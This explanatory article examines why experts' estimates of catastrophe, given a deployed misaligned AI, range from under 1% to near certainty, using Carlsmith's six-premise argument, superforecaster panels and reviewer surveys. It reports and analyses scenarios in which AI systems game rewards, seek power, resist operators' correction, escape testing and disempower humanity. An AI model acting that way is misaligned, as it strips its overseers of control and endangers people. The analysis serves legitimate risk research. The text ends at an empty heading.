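# Why expert estimates of catastrophe given misaligned AI differ by orders of magnitude

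## The probability in question and the stages behind it

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. In May 2023, hundreds of experts signed an open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but the letter did not estimate how large the risk is (Hadshar, 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*). Experts who assume, for the sake of argument, that a capable misaligned system is already in use put the chance of a catastrophe anywhere from well under 1% to near certainty.

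That figure is one of two that together make up the total risk by this route:

P(catastrophe through misaligned AI) = P(misaligned deployment) × P(catastrophe | misaligned deployment)

The upright bar means "given". Misaligned deployment means that a capable misaligned AI is in use and can act in the world, for instance by running a company's computers with access to its bank account. The last term is the conditional estimate, the probability an expert gives to catastrophe if a misaligned deployment has happened. The range from under 1% to near certainty applies only to this term.

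House fires show how a conditional probability works. Suppose that one house in 300 catches fire in a given year, and that one burning house in 50 burns to the ground. The chance that a particular house burns down this year is 1/300 × 1/50, or one in 15,000. The one-in-50 figure is conditional because it covers only houses already on fire. A faster fire brigade would lower it, but a recall of faulty toasters would not, because a recall only prevents fires from starting. The probability of catastrophe given misaligned AI is conditional in the same way, so a person can think misaligned AI is very unlikely to be deployed and still give a high estimate, or expect it to be widespread and give a low one.

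An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so conditional estimates of 0.5% and 50% differ by two orders of magnitude. This is a much larger disagreement than the one between 40% and 60%.

### Misalignment, power-seeking and disempowerment

Misaligned behaviour is competent behaviour in pursuit of the wrong goal, and many AI failures don't fit that description. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), gives the example of a program built to make money on the stock market that loses it by misjudging a share price. The program is pursuing the goal its makers intended, but doing it badly. Carlsmith compares this kind of failure to an employee giving a poor presentation, and misalignment to an employee stealing from the company. Hadshar's review describes a simple real case of misalignment. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded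 it for hitting targets along the course. The system ignored the finish line and drove in a circle, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, because that earned the most points.

Power-seeking is gaining resources, influence or freedom from correction in order to pursue some further goal. People often do this, for example by saving money before they have any particular plans, because money helps with almost any plan. A misaligned AI need not seek power. Carlsmith imagines a system that controls an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns its designers meant it to supply. People in the other town could be seriously harmed, but the system is not seeking power. It would be if it broke into other computers to get more processing capacity, or if it resisted operators who tried to remove its control of the grid.

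The worry about catastrophe depends on a link between misalignment and power-seeking. Because power is useful for nearly any goal, Carlsmith expects that an advanced system that plans ahead in pursuit of the wrong goal will, by default, have reasons to seek power. Critics dispute how strong that tendency is. If it is strong, a loss of control differs in kind from an ordinary industrial accident, such as a radioactive leak, because the system could work against the people trying to contain it.

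Disempowerment means that nearly all of humanity permanently loses control over its future. Extinction is one way this could happen, but people could also live long, comfortable lives without any say in important decisions, like an adult under a court-ordered guardianship that cannot be appealed. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Carlsmith uses a version of this definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, and treats the step from disempowerment to existential catastrophe as a claim that needs its own probability.

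### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report, which he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, breaks the argument for concern into six premises about the period up to 2070. Each premise is a stage with its own probability, given that all the earlier ones are true. The premises concern what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Such systems beat the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world that is accurate enough to show what gaining or keeping power would do for them.

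| Premise | Wording | Carlsmith's figure (2021) | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | "It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems" | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | "There will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems" | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | "It will be much harder to build" APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but which are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway" | 40% | 21% |
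| 4. High-impact failures | "Some deployed APS systems will be exposed to inputs" that lead them, because of problems with their objectives, to "seek power in unintended and high-impact ways" (say, with more than $1 trillion of damage between them) | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment | "Some of this power-seeking will scale (in aggregate)" as far as "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" | 40% | 5.4% |
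| 6. Catastrophe | "This disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe" | 95% | 5.1% |

The timelines figure comes from his own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers with other forecasts to substitute theirs. On incentives, he expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks, but leaves a 20% chance that collections of specialised tools will do the work instead. He gives alignment difficulty only 40% because a system has to behave well just in the situations it will actually meet, which may be much easier than being safe in every conceivable situation, and because he expects testing to expose many of the problems beforehand.

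Carlsmith puts high-impact failures at 65% largely because the estimate assumes strong incentives and difficult alignment. Under those conditions, tempting but misaligned systems are within reach of many companies and governments, and Carlsmith expects the less careful among them to deploy first and put pressure on the rest. The other 35% reflects the possibility that such failures are avoided. Smaller failures may come early enough to provoke an adequate response, the systems may be too limited to do much damage, and companies and regulators have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar failure.

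For disempowerment he drops to 40%. A trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but it is far short of humans losing control. He doesn't think the first would inevitably lead to the second, especially in a slow takeoff, where AI goes gradually from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Still, a world that has let the damage get that far is poorly placed to avoid losing control. He says he has thought least about the last premise, which he puts at 95% rather than higher because the AI systems in charge might build a good future anyway.

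The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all six premises, and he asks readers not to put much weight on the numbers. When he used low-end and then high-end figures for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was considering that day. One author's estimates can therefore span an order of magnitude even when the definitions stay the same.

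In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to above 10% without publishing new figures for the premises. His latest estimate, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), is a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies like Anthropic are building destroys "the entire future of the human species". That figure has no end date and isn't broken down into premises, so it doesn't measure quite the same thing as the 2021 report's estimate.

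Neither revision shows how his conditional estimate changed, if at all. In 2021 he put the chance of the first three premises holding at 21%, and the chance of catastrophe if they held at 25%. Raising the 21% to 42% would double the total to about 10%, and so would raising the 25% to 50%. The first change would mean that he had come to expect more misaligned systems, and the second that he had come to expect less chance of surviving them.

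### Where the condition cuts the chain

Timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty lead up to the condition. They describe how the world comes to contain powerful misaligned systems that somebody wants to use. High-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe describe what follows, and their product is the conditional estimate:

0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.25

A reader who regards the timelines premise as certain can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the total from about 5% to about 8% but leaves the conditional estimate at 25%. Setting the incentives and alignment-difficulty premises to 100% as well raises the total to 25%, because the conditional estimate is then the only factor below 100%.

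But the estimate depends on which stage it starts from. Starting after the high-impact failures, when harmful power-seeking has already occurred, removes the 0.65 and leaves 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%. Two people who agree on every premise can therefore report 25% and 38% if one hears "a misaligned AI is out there" and the other hears "a misaligned AI has just done a trillion dollars of damage".

Strictly speaking, misaligned deployment falls between those two starting points. Carlsmith treats deployment as the moment when a system leaves development and testing for a position of real-world influence, and he includes "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of its test environment. His alignment-difficulty premise concerns only how hard safe systems are to build, so it can be true even if nobody has deployed anything. His high-impact-failures premise requires both that somebody deploys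 a misaligned system and that the system then does enormous damage. Some of his 35% doubt about that premise must come from the chance that people hold back from deploying, and that part no longer applies once deployment has happened. The conditional estimate therefore lies between 25%, if none of the doubt was of this kind, and 38%, if all of it was. His published figures don't allow a more exact estimate.

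An appendix to the same report gives a third figure. There Carlsmith compresses the argument into three premises, the last of which covers everything from deployed misaligned systems to existential catastrophe, and he gives that step 20%. The total is again about 5%, and he reports that he found this cross-check at least somewhat helpful. The conditions differ slightly, since the short version leaves out the premise about incentives. The 20%, 25% and 38% figures all come from one person with one set of views. These differences are small compared with the gap between experts, but anyone comparing two published conditional estimates should first find out where each one starts.

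Shorter versions of the argument can be split at the same point. Hadshar's review has four steps: some AI systems become capable enough to be dangerous, some of those develop misaligned goals, some of the misaligned ones seek power, and the power-seeking ends in human disempowerment and existential catastrophe. An estimate conditional on misaligned AI takes the first two steps as given and covers the last two. Hadshar reviews the evidence for misaligned goals and for power-seeking and finds it concerning but inconclusive. Hadshar does not examine the final step, from power-seeking to catastrophe, in the same way, although a large part of the conditional estimate depends on it.

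### What the conditional estimate does to the total

Take a 10% chance of misaligned deployment and two conditional estimates, 0.5% and 25%. Both are figures that people have arrived at in earnest. The 25% is Carlsmith's, and the 0.5% is what a panel of superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a proven record on short-range questions) implied by their answers to the same last three premises, as reported by Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The total risks are:

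- 0.10 × 0.005 = 0.05%, or one chance in 2,000
- 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5%, or one chance in 40

The fifty-fold gap between the conditional estimates produces a fifty-fold gap in the total, whatever the chance of misaligned deployment. It also changes how much a safety measure is worth. A testing regime that halves the chance of misaligned deployment, from 10% to 5%, lowers the total by 1.25 percentage points at the higher estimate and 0.025 points at the lower one. A government might pay a great deal for the larger reduction but hesitate to pay for the smaller one.

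*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces each risk from a hazard, or potential source of harm, through an event to a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Assessors often have good reason to stop before the consequence, because they can test a system for misaligned behaviour but cannot run a trial in which humans lose control. But an assessor who uses misaligned deployment as a measurable stand-in for catastrophe still needs to estimate the probability of catastrophe given misaligned deployment. Without that estimate, a 10% chance of misaligned deployment could mean a total risk of one in 2,000 or one in 40. Leaving the estimate out in effect sets it to 100%, an assumption that few experts would accept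 and that the assessor may not notice making.

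## Where along the chain the estimates diverge

The superforecasters behind the 0.5% conditional estimate were more worried than Carlsmith about the stages leading up to a misaligned deployment, but less worried about what happens afterwards.

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment, whose superforecasters would review Carlsmith's report and put their own probabilities on its premises. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters did this independently. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another, and more superforecasters added their judgments. It reopened the questions in May 2023 for a final round. The May column below gives the median of all the forecasters' last answers.

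| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters, alone (Sept 2022) | Superforecasters, final (May 2023) | Carlsmith ÷ final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% | 0.7 |
| *First three multiplied* | *21%* | *29%* | *42%* | *0.5* |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | 2.6 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 8 |
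| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 2.4 |
| *Last three multiplied* | *25%* | *3.1%* | *0.5%* | *about 50* |

The panel's combined figure for the first three premises is twice Carlsmith's, but his figure for the last three, which make up the conditional estimate, is about 50 times the panel's. Disempowerment contributes a factor of eight, slightly more than half of the gap in orders of magnitude, and high-impact failures and catastrophe contribute about 2.5 each. Once a trillion dollars of damage has occurred, the panel puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% and Carlsmith puts it at 38%, which is still a 19-fold gap.

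Between the two rounds, the panel's median moved away from Carlsmith's figure on all six premises. Discussion and the people who joined later may each account for some of this shift, but the medians don't show how much.

The 50-fold figure is rough, because the product of several medians need not match what any forecaster believes. Multiplying each forecaster's own three answers from September 2022 instead gives a median just under 1%. A third method starts from the panel's stated total for all six premises, which was 1% in May 2023, and divides it by 42% to get a conditional estimate of about 2.4%. Carlsmith's estimate is therefore somewhere between ten and 50 times the panel's, depending on the method.

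The panelists also disagreed widely with each other. Two of the 21 gave conditional estimates of about 20% when working alone, close to Carlsmith's 25%, while several gave estimates below one in 10,000. Good Judgment classed ten of the 21 as AI experts, and their median was about 0.3%, compared with about 5% for the eleven non-experts. The groups are small enough that one changed answer could move either median a good deal, but the result does not fit the idea that knowing more about AI always makes people more worried.

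Good Judgment also asked the panel how likely humanity is to go extinct or have its future drastically curtailed by 2200 because it lost control of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across the board), assuming AGI exists by 2070. In May 2023 the panel answered 6%. This is higher than its estimate conditional on misaligned deployment, though one would expect it to be lower, since AGI could exist and be well behaved. The extra 130 years must explain some of the difference, but the answer is a reason to treat 0.5% as the low end of what these forecasters believed.

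Carlsmith did not move his estimate far towards the panel's. He wrote that the reviewers' arguments had not changed his mind much, and that he was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters' raw numbers on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does.

### The invited reviewers

Open Philanthropy had earlier sought reviews from people closer to the subject, including philosophers and AI researchers. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects them in a public spreadsheet. Most reviewers filled in the same form, so their answers can be compared premise by premise. Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) gives his views as of July 2021, and Garfinkel's form of the same title gives both numbers and long explanations. Nate Soares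 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment, instead wrote a free-form review, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure much too low. Carlsmith added Lifland's review in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023.

The table shows the product of each reviewer's last three answers and the reviewer's stated objection most relevant to those answers. A warning shot is a harmful but recoverable AI failure that shows the danger before a catastrophe.

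| Reviewer | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Conditional estimate | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | – | – | – | 95% (one figure for all three) | Expects an incompetent response, even to warning shots |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 98% | 84% | Suitable warning shots may never come; doubts society would respond well |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | no answer | 71% (two premises only) | His main objections concern the earlier premises |
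| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 95% | 68% | Thinks the report underweights the problem of many actors |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 98% | 40% | Thinks the report treats decisions to deploy as too rational |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 90% | 36% | Wants more on the balance between aligned and misaligned AIs, and on human advantages other than intelligence |
| *Carlsmith* | *65%* | *40%* | *95%* | *25%* | *For reference* |
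| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 80% | 16% | Somewhat more hopeful about avoiding high-impact failures |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 75% | 11% | Unsure what accidental disempowerment would look like |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 50% | 6.5% | Other AIs and institutions would keep a rogue system in check |
| Anonymous 1 | 10% | 90% | 70% | 6.3% | Warning shots and feedback would prevent high-impact failures |
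| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.15% | Doubts that disempowerment would be permanent |
| Anonymous 2 | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | far below 0.001% | Human misuse might supply the warning shots; may have misread the last premise |

Estimates of disempowerment vary most. Excluding Anonymous 2, they range from 0.5% to 95%, a factor of 190. Estimates of high-impact failures vary by a factor of about ten, and those of catastrophe by a factor of two. The superforecasters' solo answers show the same pattern. Without the five highest and five lowest answers to each premise, they range from 5% to 50% for high-impact failures, from 1% to 29% for disempowerment, and from 20% to 98% for catastrophe.

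The median conditional estimate among the twelve reviewers is about 26%, almost the same as Carlsmith's. This agreement is weak support for his number, because Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers and several had worked on AI risk for years. The spread is more informative, since even in this fairly close circle the named reviewers' conditional estimates differ by a factor of more than 600.

Total risk can hide these differences. Wallace, a philosopher, put the total at 2%, below Carlsmith's 5%, but his conditional estimate is nearly three times Carlsmith's. His total is low because he gave only a 10% chance that the relevant systems will be possible by 2070. Thorstad, also a philosopher, put the total at 0.00002%, or one in five million. His conditional estimate, about one in 700, is thousands of times higher because he mostly doubts the earlier premises, including alignment difficulty,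 to which he gave 0.1%.

### Where one stage ends and the next begins

Aschenbrenner and the first anonymous reviewer reached nearly the same conditional estimate but disagree about which step is unlikely. Aschenbrenner thinks a trillion-dollar failure is likely, but that people would then stop the system responsible. The anonymous reviewer thinks such a failure is very unlikely, but that if one happened, humans would probably lose control. Both expect society to correct its mistakes, but they disagree about whether it would do so before or after a failure of that size.

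Garfinkel found it hard to judge the two premises separately. A trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic, wasted resources or a costly political conflict, and some of those would be much stronger signs of a coming takeover than others. He would rather have estimated disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that there was some ambiguity, and added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without doing any damage, for instance by building a very successful separate economy. A reviewer's 30% for disempowerment therefore depends on which trillion-dollar failure that reviewer had in mind. It is safer to compare the product of the two premises' probabilities. For the step from misaligned systems to disempowerment, that product is 26% for Carlsmith, 15% for Garfinkel, 13% for Aschenbrenner and about 1% for the final superforecaster panel.

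Aschenbrenner's estimate is low because he thinks competition would constrain a misaligned AI. Powerful agents such as large companies and rival states already have aims that differ from everyone else's, and other agents keep them in check. He expects a misaligned AI to emerge among many other advanced systems, some of them specialised in cyber defence, which people could turn against it. Governments could also block its access to computer chips or destroy its data centres. He makes exceptions for a very sudden jump in capability, which would leave the misaligned system without rivals, and for long-running deception by many systems at once.

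Carlsmith replied that competition among AIs does not protect humans unless humans can compete too. Humans hold one another in check, and no single human has taken over the world, but chimpanzees are still at humanity's mercy. If nobody knows how to align advanced systems, the rival systems people would rely on are also misaligned, and using one to fight another means giving it more resources and freedom. He regards such defences as mostly temporary. The two therefore disagree mainly about how long people without reliably aligned systems could hold their own against misaligned ones.

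### Whether losing control would be a catastrophe

Carlsmith gave the last premise 95%, and five of the ten reviewers who gave it a separate figure said 90% or more. The superforecasters' median was 76.5% when they worked alone and 40% at the end. Lowering this premise alone from 95% to 40% more than halves the conditional estimate.

Aschenbrenner, who said 50%, gave two reasons for doubt. He argued that people would fight hard against a system with terrible goals and would probably win, so a system that did take control would tend to have goals that were only slightly wrong. His example was an AI that maximises economic output, properly understood, and neglects opera. He compared the result to having a political party one dislikes win power. He also noted that evolution, a crude process, produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, and he saw no clear reason why AI training could not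 do the same.

Carlsmith disagrees on both counts. In most scenarios where humans lose control, he expects that they wanted to prevent it but failed, so he sees no reason to expect the systems that succeed to be the mild ones. A goal that correlates with human welfare today may no longer do so when a very capable system pursues it to an extreme. He does not expect a system trained to maximise clicks on a website to end up with anything like human morality.

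Much of this disagreement repeats the one about disempowerment. If correction is easy, takeovers are rare and the ones that happen are probably tolerable, whereas if it is hard, takeovers are more common and nothing screens out the bad ones. A person's view of correction therefore raises or lowers their estimates for two of the three premises together, so people who disagree about it end up further apart than they would by disagreeing about either premise alone.

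Some of the gap comes from disagreement over what counts as disempowerment. Garfinkel, who gave the premise 75%, imagined a system like a benign dictator, which cares about welfare and equality but refuses to be switched off, and was not sure that this counted. Carlsmith thinks it does not, at least in the relevant sense, if people can still direct large amounts of resources as they wish. Garfinkel also suggested that humans might mistreat AI systems that matter morally, in which case losing control by accident could be better than keeping it. Tarsney similarly raised the possibility that humans ought to have handed over power and had failed to. More evidence about how AI systems behave would not settle these questions of value.

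### Estimates of the total risk

Most published figures do not separate the stages. The best-known set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions, ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar and the institute report that 169 forecasters took part, in a four-stage process meant to reward both accurate predictions and persuasive arguments. The median answers for human extinction caused by AI were:

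| Extinction caused by AI by | Superforecasters (2022) | AI experts (2022) | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | about 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | about 8 |

The two groups differ most about the near future. The medians also don't show how much answers vary within each group. Among the superforecasters' answers for 2100, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. The 29 AI experts' answers were closer together, but even without two outliers they ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

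The factor of 100 billion probably exaggerates how far people's real beliefs differ. Forecasters can check whether events they gave a 75% chance happen three-quarters of the time, but checking one-in-a-million forecasts this way would take something like a million of them. Nobody has therefore had much practice at telling one in a million from one in a billion. The spread among AI experts, roughly three orders of magnitude, is a better guide to how much people disagree.

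Each of these tournament figures combines the chance that powerful AI arrives in time, the chance that it is misaligned, and the chance that it then kills everyone, so none is a conditional estimate. Someone who thinks misaligned deployment is 38% likely and extinction after it 1% likely will report 0.38%, and so will someone who swaps the two probabilities. The eight-fold gap for 2100 is smaller than the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecaster panel on the conditional estimate. That could be because the tournament groups agree more about the later stages than Carlsmith and the panel did, or because their differences on earlier stages partly cancel out, as Carlsmith's and the panel's do, and the medians fit either explanation.

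The figures so far date from 2021 to 2023. Their age matters less for the conditional estimate than for the total, since a mistake about when powerful AI would arrive doesn't affect an estimate that assumes misaligned AI exists. It still matters somewhat, because newer systems have given people more evidence about how AI behaves and how institutions react.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome from each of 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts put that chance at 10% or more for 18 of the risks, including 21.5% for dangerous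 AI capabilities. In a scenario with pragmatic safety measures, five risks remained above 10% and all 24 were above 5%.

These numbers are much higher than the tournament's, even though they cover a much shorter period, largely because the threshold for harm is lower. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparably large harm to things such as democratic institutions. Carlsmith's high-impact-failures premise, which comes two stages before existential catastrophe, requires ten times that financial loss. The study's figures are also averages rather than medians, so a few very high answers can pull them up. They are conditional on an assumption about safety measures, not about misalignment. The dangerous-capabilities category covers misuse by malicious people and plain malfunction as well as misaligned systems, so a 21.5% answer there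 measures something very different from Carlsmith's 25%.

### The 2023 study of disagreement

Forecasters in the tournament changed their minds very little, even though the institute paid them for persuading others. The institute then ran a smaller study in April and May 2023 to find out why the disagreement lasts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the study as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement. The work later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

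The study had 22 participants. The concerned group consisted of 11 experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts on the subject. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

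Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population stays below a million, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptical group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which left a gap of about 170-fold.

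The discussion contributed little even to the small movement towards agreement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public had begun paying to AI risk after the release of the language model GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap either, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The samples are small and the institute picked people because they disagreed, so the medians do not represent experts in general, and the study is more useful for locating the disagreement than for measuring how common it is.

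Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive does not explain the gap either. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by its estimate of arrival gives about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics, so the gap stays about the same.

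The Forecasting Research Institute names four expectations that do separate the groups:

- how long AI will take to become far more capable than humans in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
- whether killing every living human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the dangers

Assuming misalignment removes most of the disagreement about dangerous goals, but some remains because misaligned goals vary in how dangerous they are. Carlsmith's grid controller, which leaves one town without power, is misaligned but has no reason to wipe anybody out. The other three expectations still apply in full after a misaligned deployment. The groups differ by centuries on the pace of progress. The median concerned participant said AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045,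 and the median sceptic said 2450. The difficulty of killing everyone matters most under a definition close to extinction, as in this study, and less under Carlsmith's definition, where people can lose control and survive. The two groups come close to agreeing about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years.

Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask for an estimate conditional on misalignment, so we can't tell from their study how much of the 170-fold gap comes from disagreement about whether AI will develop dangerous goals. The Good Judgment figures suggest it may be a modest share. In May 2023 those superforecasters put the probability that alignment is difficult at 58%, above Carlsmith's 40%, yet their overall estimate of catastrophe was far below his. They were not necessarily the same people as the sceptics in the institute's study, and how hard it is to build safe systems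 is not quite the same question as how often AI develops dangerous goals. But if the nine superforecasters among the sceptics thought similarly, assuming misalignment would raise their estimates somewhat and leave most of the gap.

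## How the wording and scale of the question change the answer

Part of the spread in published estimates comes from differences in the questions asked. Suppose two experts agree that a deployed misaligned AI has a 20% chance of taking control while leaving people alive, and a 2% chance of killing everyone. If one answers a survey about extinction and the other a survey about disempowerment, which covers both outcomes, their answers will be 2% and 22%, which differ by a factor of 11 even though the experts agree.

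Experts who disagree about the world would still give different estimates if they all answered the same question. The 2023 study of the concerned and sceptical groups helps to separate this disagreement from differences caused by the questions, because the same 22 people answered questions about several outcomes and several periods.

### Extinction, mass death and disempowerment

Besides existential catastrophe, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a range of other outcomes by 2100. The group medians were:

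| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptical | Concerned ÷ sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe (final answers) | 20% | 0.12% | about 170 |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% | 800 |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% | 18 |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years | 32% | 1% | 32 |
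| Population falls below half its 2023 level, without extinction | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| Very low well-being, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% | 0.5 |
| Very low well-being, mainly through misalignment, accidents or side effects | 1% | 2.5% | 0.4 |

(Some ratios differ from what the printed medians give, because the study calculated them before rounding.)

The groups are furthest apart on extinction, while the sceptics are more pessimistic about very low well-being. The five-fold gap on a halved population makes the groups look closer than they are, because that answer excludes extinction and people who expect extinction have less probability left for it. The question about 60% of people dying is a better comparison because it includes extinction. The gap is 170-fold on existential catastrophe and 32-fold on this question, which is about a third smaller in orders of magnitude. Disagreement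 about whether a few people would survive doesn't explain the rest of the gap.

The sceptics consider existential catastrophe much less likely than mass death. Their median estimate for existential catastrophe is about an eighth of their median for 60% of people dying, compared with more than half for the concerned group. One sceptic thought an all-out nuclear war with today's stockpiles would very probably kill 60% of people but probably not 99.99%, and expected much the same of an engineered virus. They reasoned that news would travel faster than the disaster, giving some people time to isolate themselves. Another sceptic pointed to Iqaluit, a town of nearly 10,000 in the Canadian Arctic reachable only by air or sea. A third estimated that more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea live by subsistence farming in rural areas. If they survived, those people alone would keep the population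 above the study's limit of one million, although the study also counts a permanent fall in world output to below $1 trillion a year as an existential catastrophe.

The concerned participants replied that these obstacles apply only to an AI with weapons like ours. A far more capable system could invent new weapons, or first spend years running an economy that left hardly anyone out of its reach. One participant argued that a system misaligned enough to kill 60% of people would have no particular reason to spare the others, since it could use their energy and materials and they might resist it. Another thought our failure to imagine a method was weak evidence that a much smarter system would also fail to find one.

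This disagreement is about what would happen, so rewording the question would not settle it. But it hardly affects estimates of the chance that humans lose control, because a system can take power without finding every subsistence farmer.

An expert who counts every AI takeover as a catastrophe gives a higher figure than one who counts only takeovers that kill nearly everyone. The study's definition excludes almost all disempowerment without mass death, though it includes a permanent economic collapse below a $1 trillion limit. One sceptic raised their estimate from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly after noticing that a collapse leading to extinction after 2100 would count. They then lowered it to 0.2% after working out that a fall below the limit implies the deaths of at least 85% of people. A concerned participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people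 survive, which they put at 10%. Under Carlsmith's definition of disempowerment, their estimate would have stayed at about 65%.

### How far ahead the question looks

Changing the period brings the groups closer still. A survey within the study asked for the chance that at least one of six bad outcomes would happen in each of three periods:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
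| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The last row comes from a separate question about whether none of the outcomes would happen, so the rows above need not add up to it. The concerned group puts nearly all of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics put most of theirs later. So many sceptics expect AI to do serious harm eventually, and some of the disagreement about 2100 is about timing.

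The 40% and 30% cover six outcomes, which are three kinds of extinction, a halved population and two kinds of very low well-being, so they do not show that the groups nearly agree about extinction. Well-being counts as very low if the median country scores below 4 out of 10 when people rate their own lives. Bolivia, the median country for 2020 to 2022, scored about 5.7. A stable dictatorship that used AI to watch everyone and made them miserable could meet this threshold without killing anybody.

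The groups' answers for 2100 divide this category very differently. The sceptics' medians for the six outcomes add up to about 7.6%. Very low well-being accounts for 6.5 points of that, the halved population for one point, and extinction for roughly 0.06. For the concerned group, extinction makes up about two-thirds of the corresponding sum. The study did not break down the later centuries this way, so the sceptics' 30% could include a lot of extinction risk or very little.

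Short summaries tend to leave out which outcomes an estimate covers. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a newsletter from 80,000 Hours, reports that the sceptics gave a 30% chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes" over 1,000 years, but doesn't list those outcomes. The same bullet points include the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction by 2100. A reader could easily conclude that the longer period alone raises the sceptics' estimate from 0.38% to 30%, but the two figures also cover different outcomes and come from different groups of people.

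The question's end date should matter less for an estimate that assumes misaligned AI than for an estimate of the total risk. One sceptic gave three reasons for expecting little danger this century: powerful AI will take a long time to arrive, it will then take time to become misaligned, and killing everyone would take a long time after that. Assuming that misaligned AI has been deployed removes only the first two delays. Someone who expects a slow loss of control may therefore still give a lower estimate if the question ends in 2070 or 2100, especially if they imagine the AI being deployed late in that period.

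### Percentages and odds

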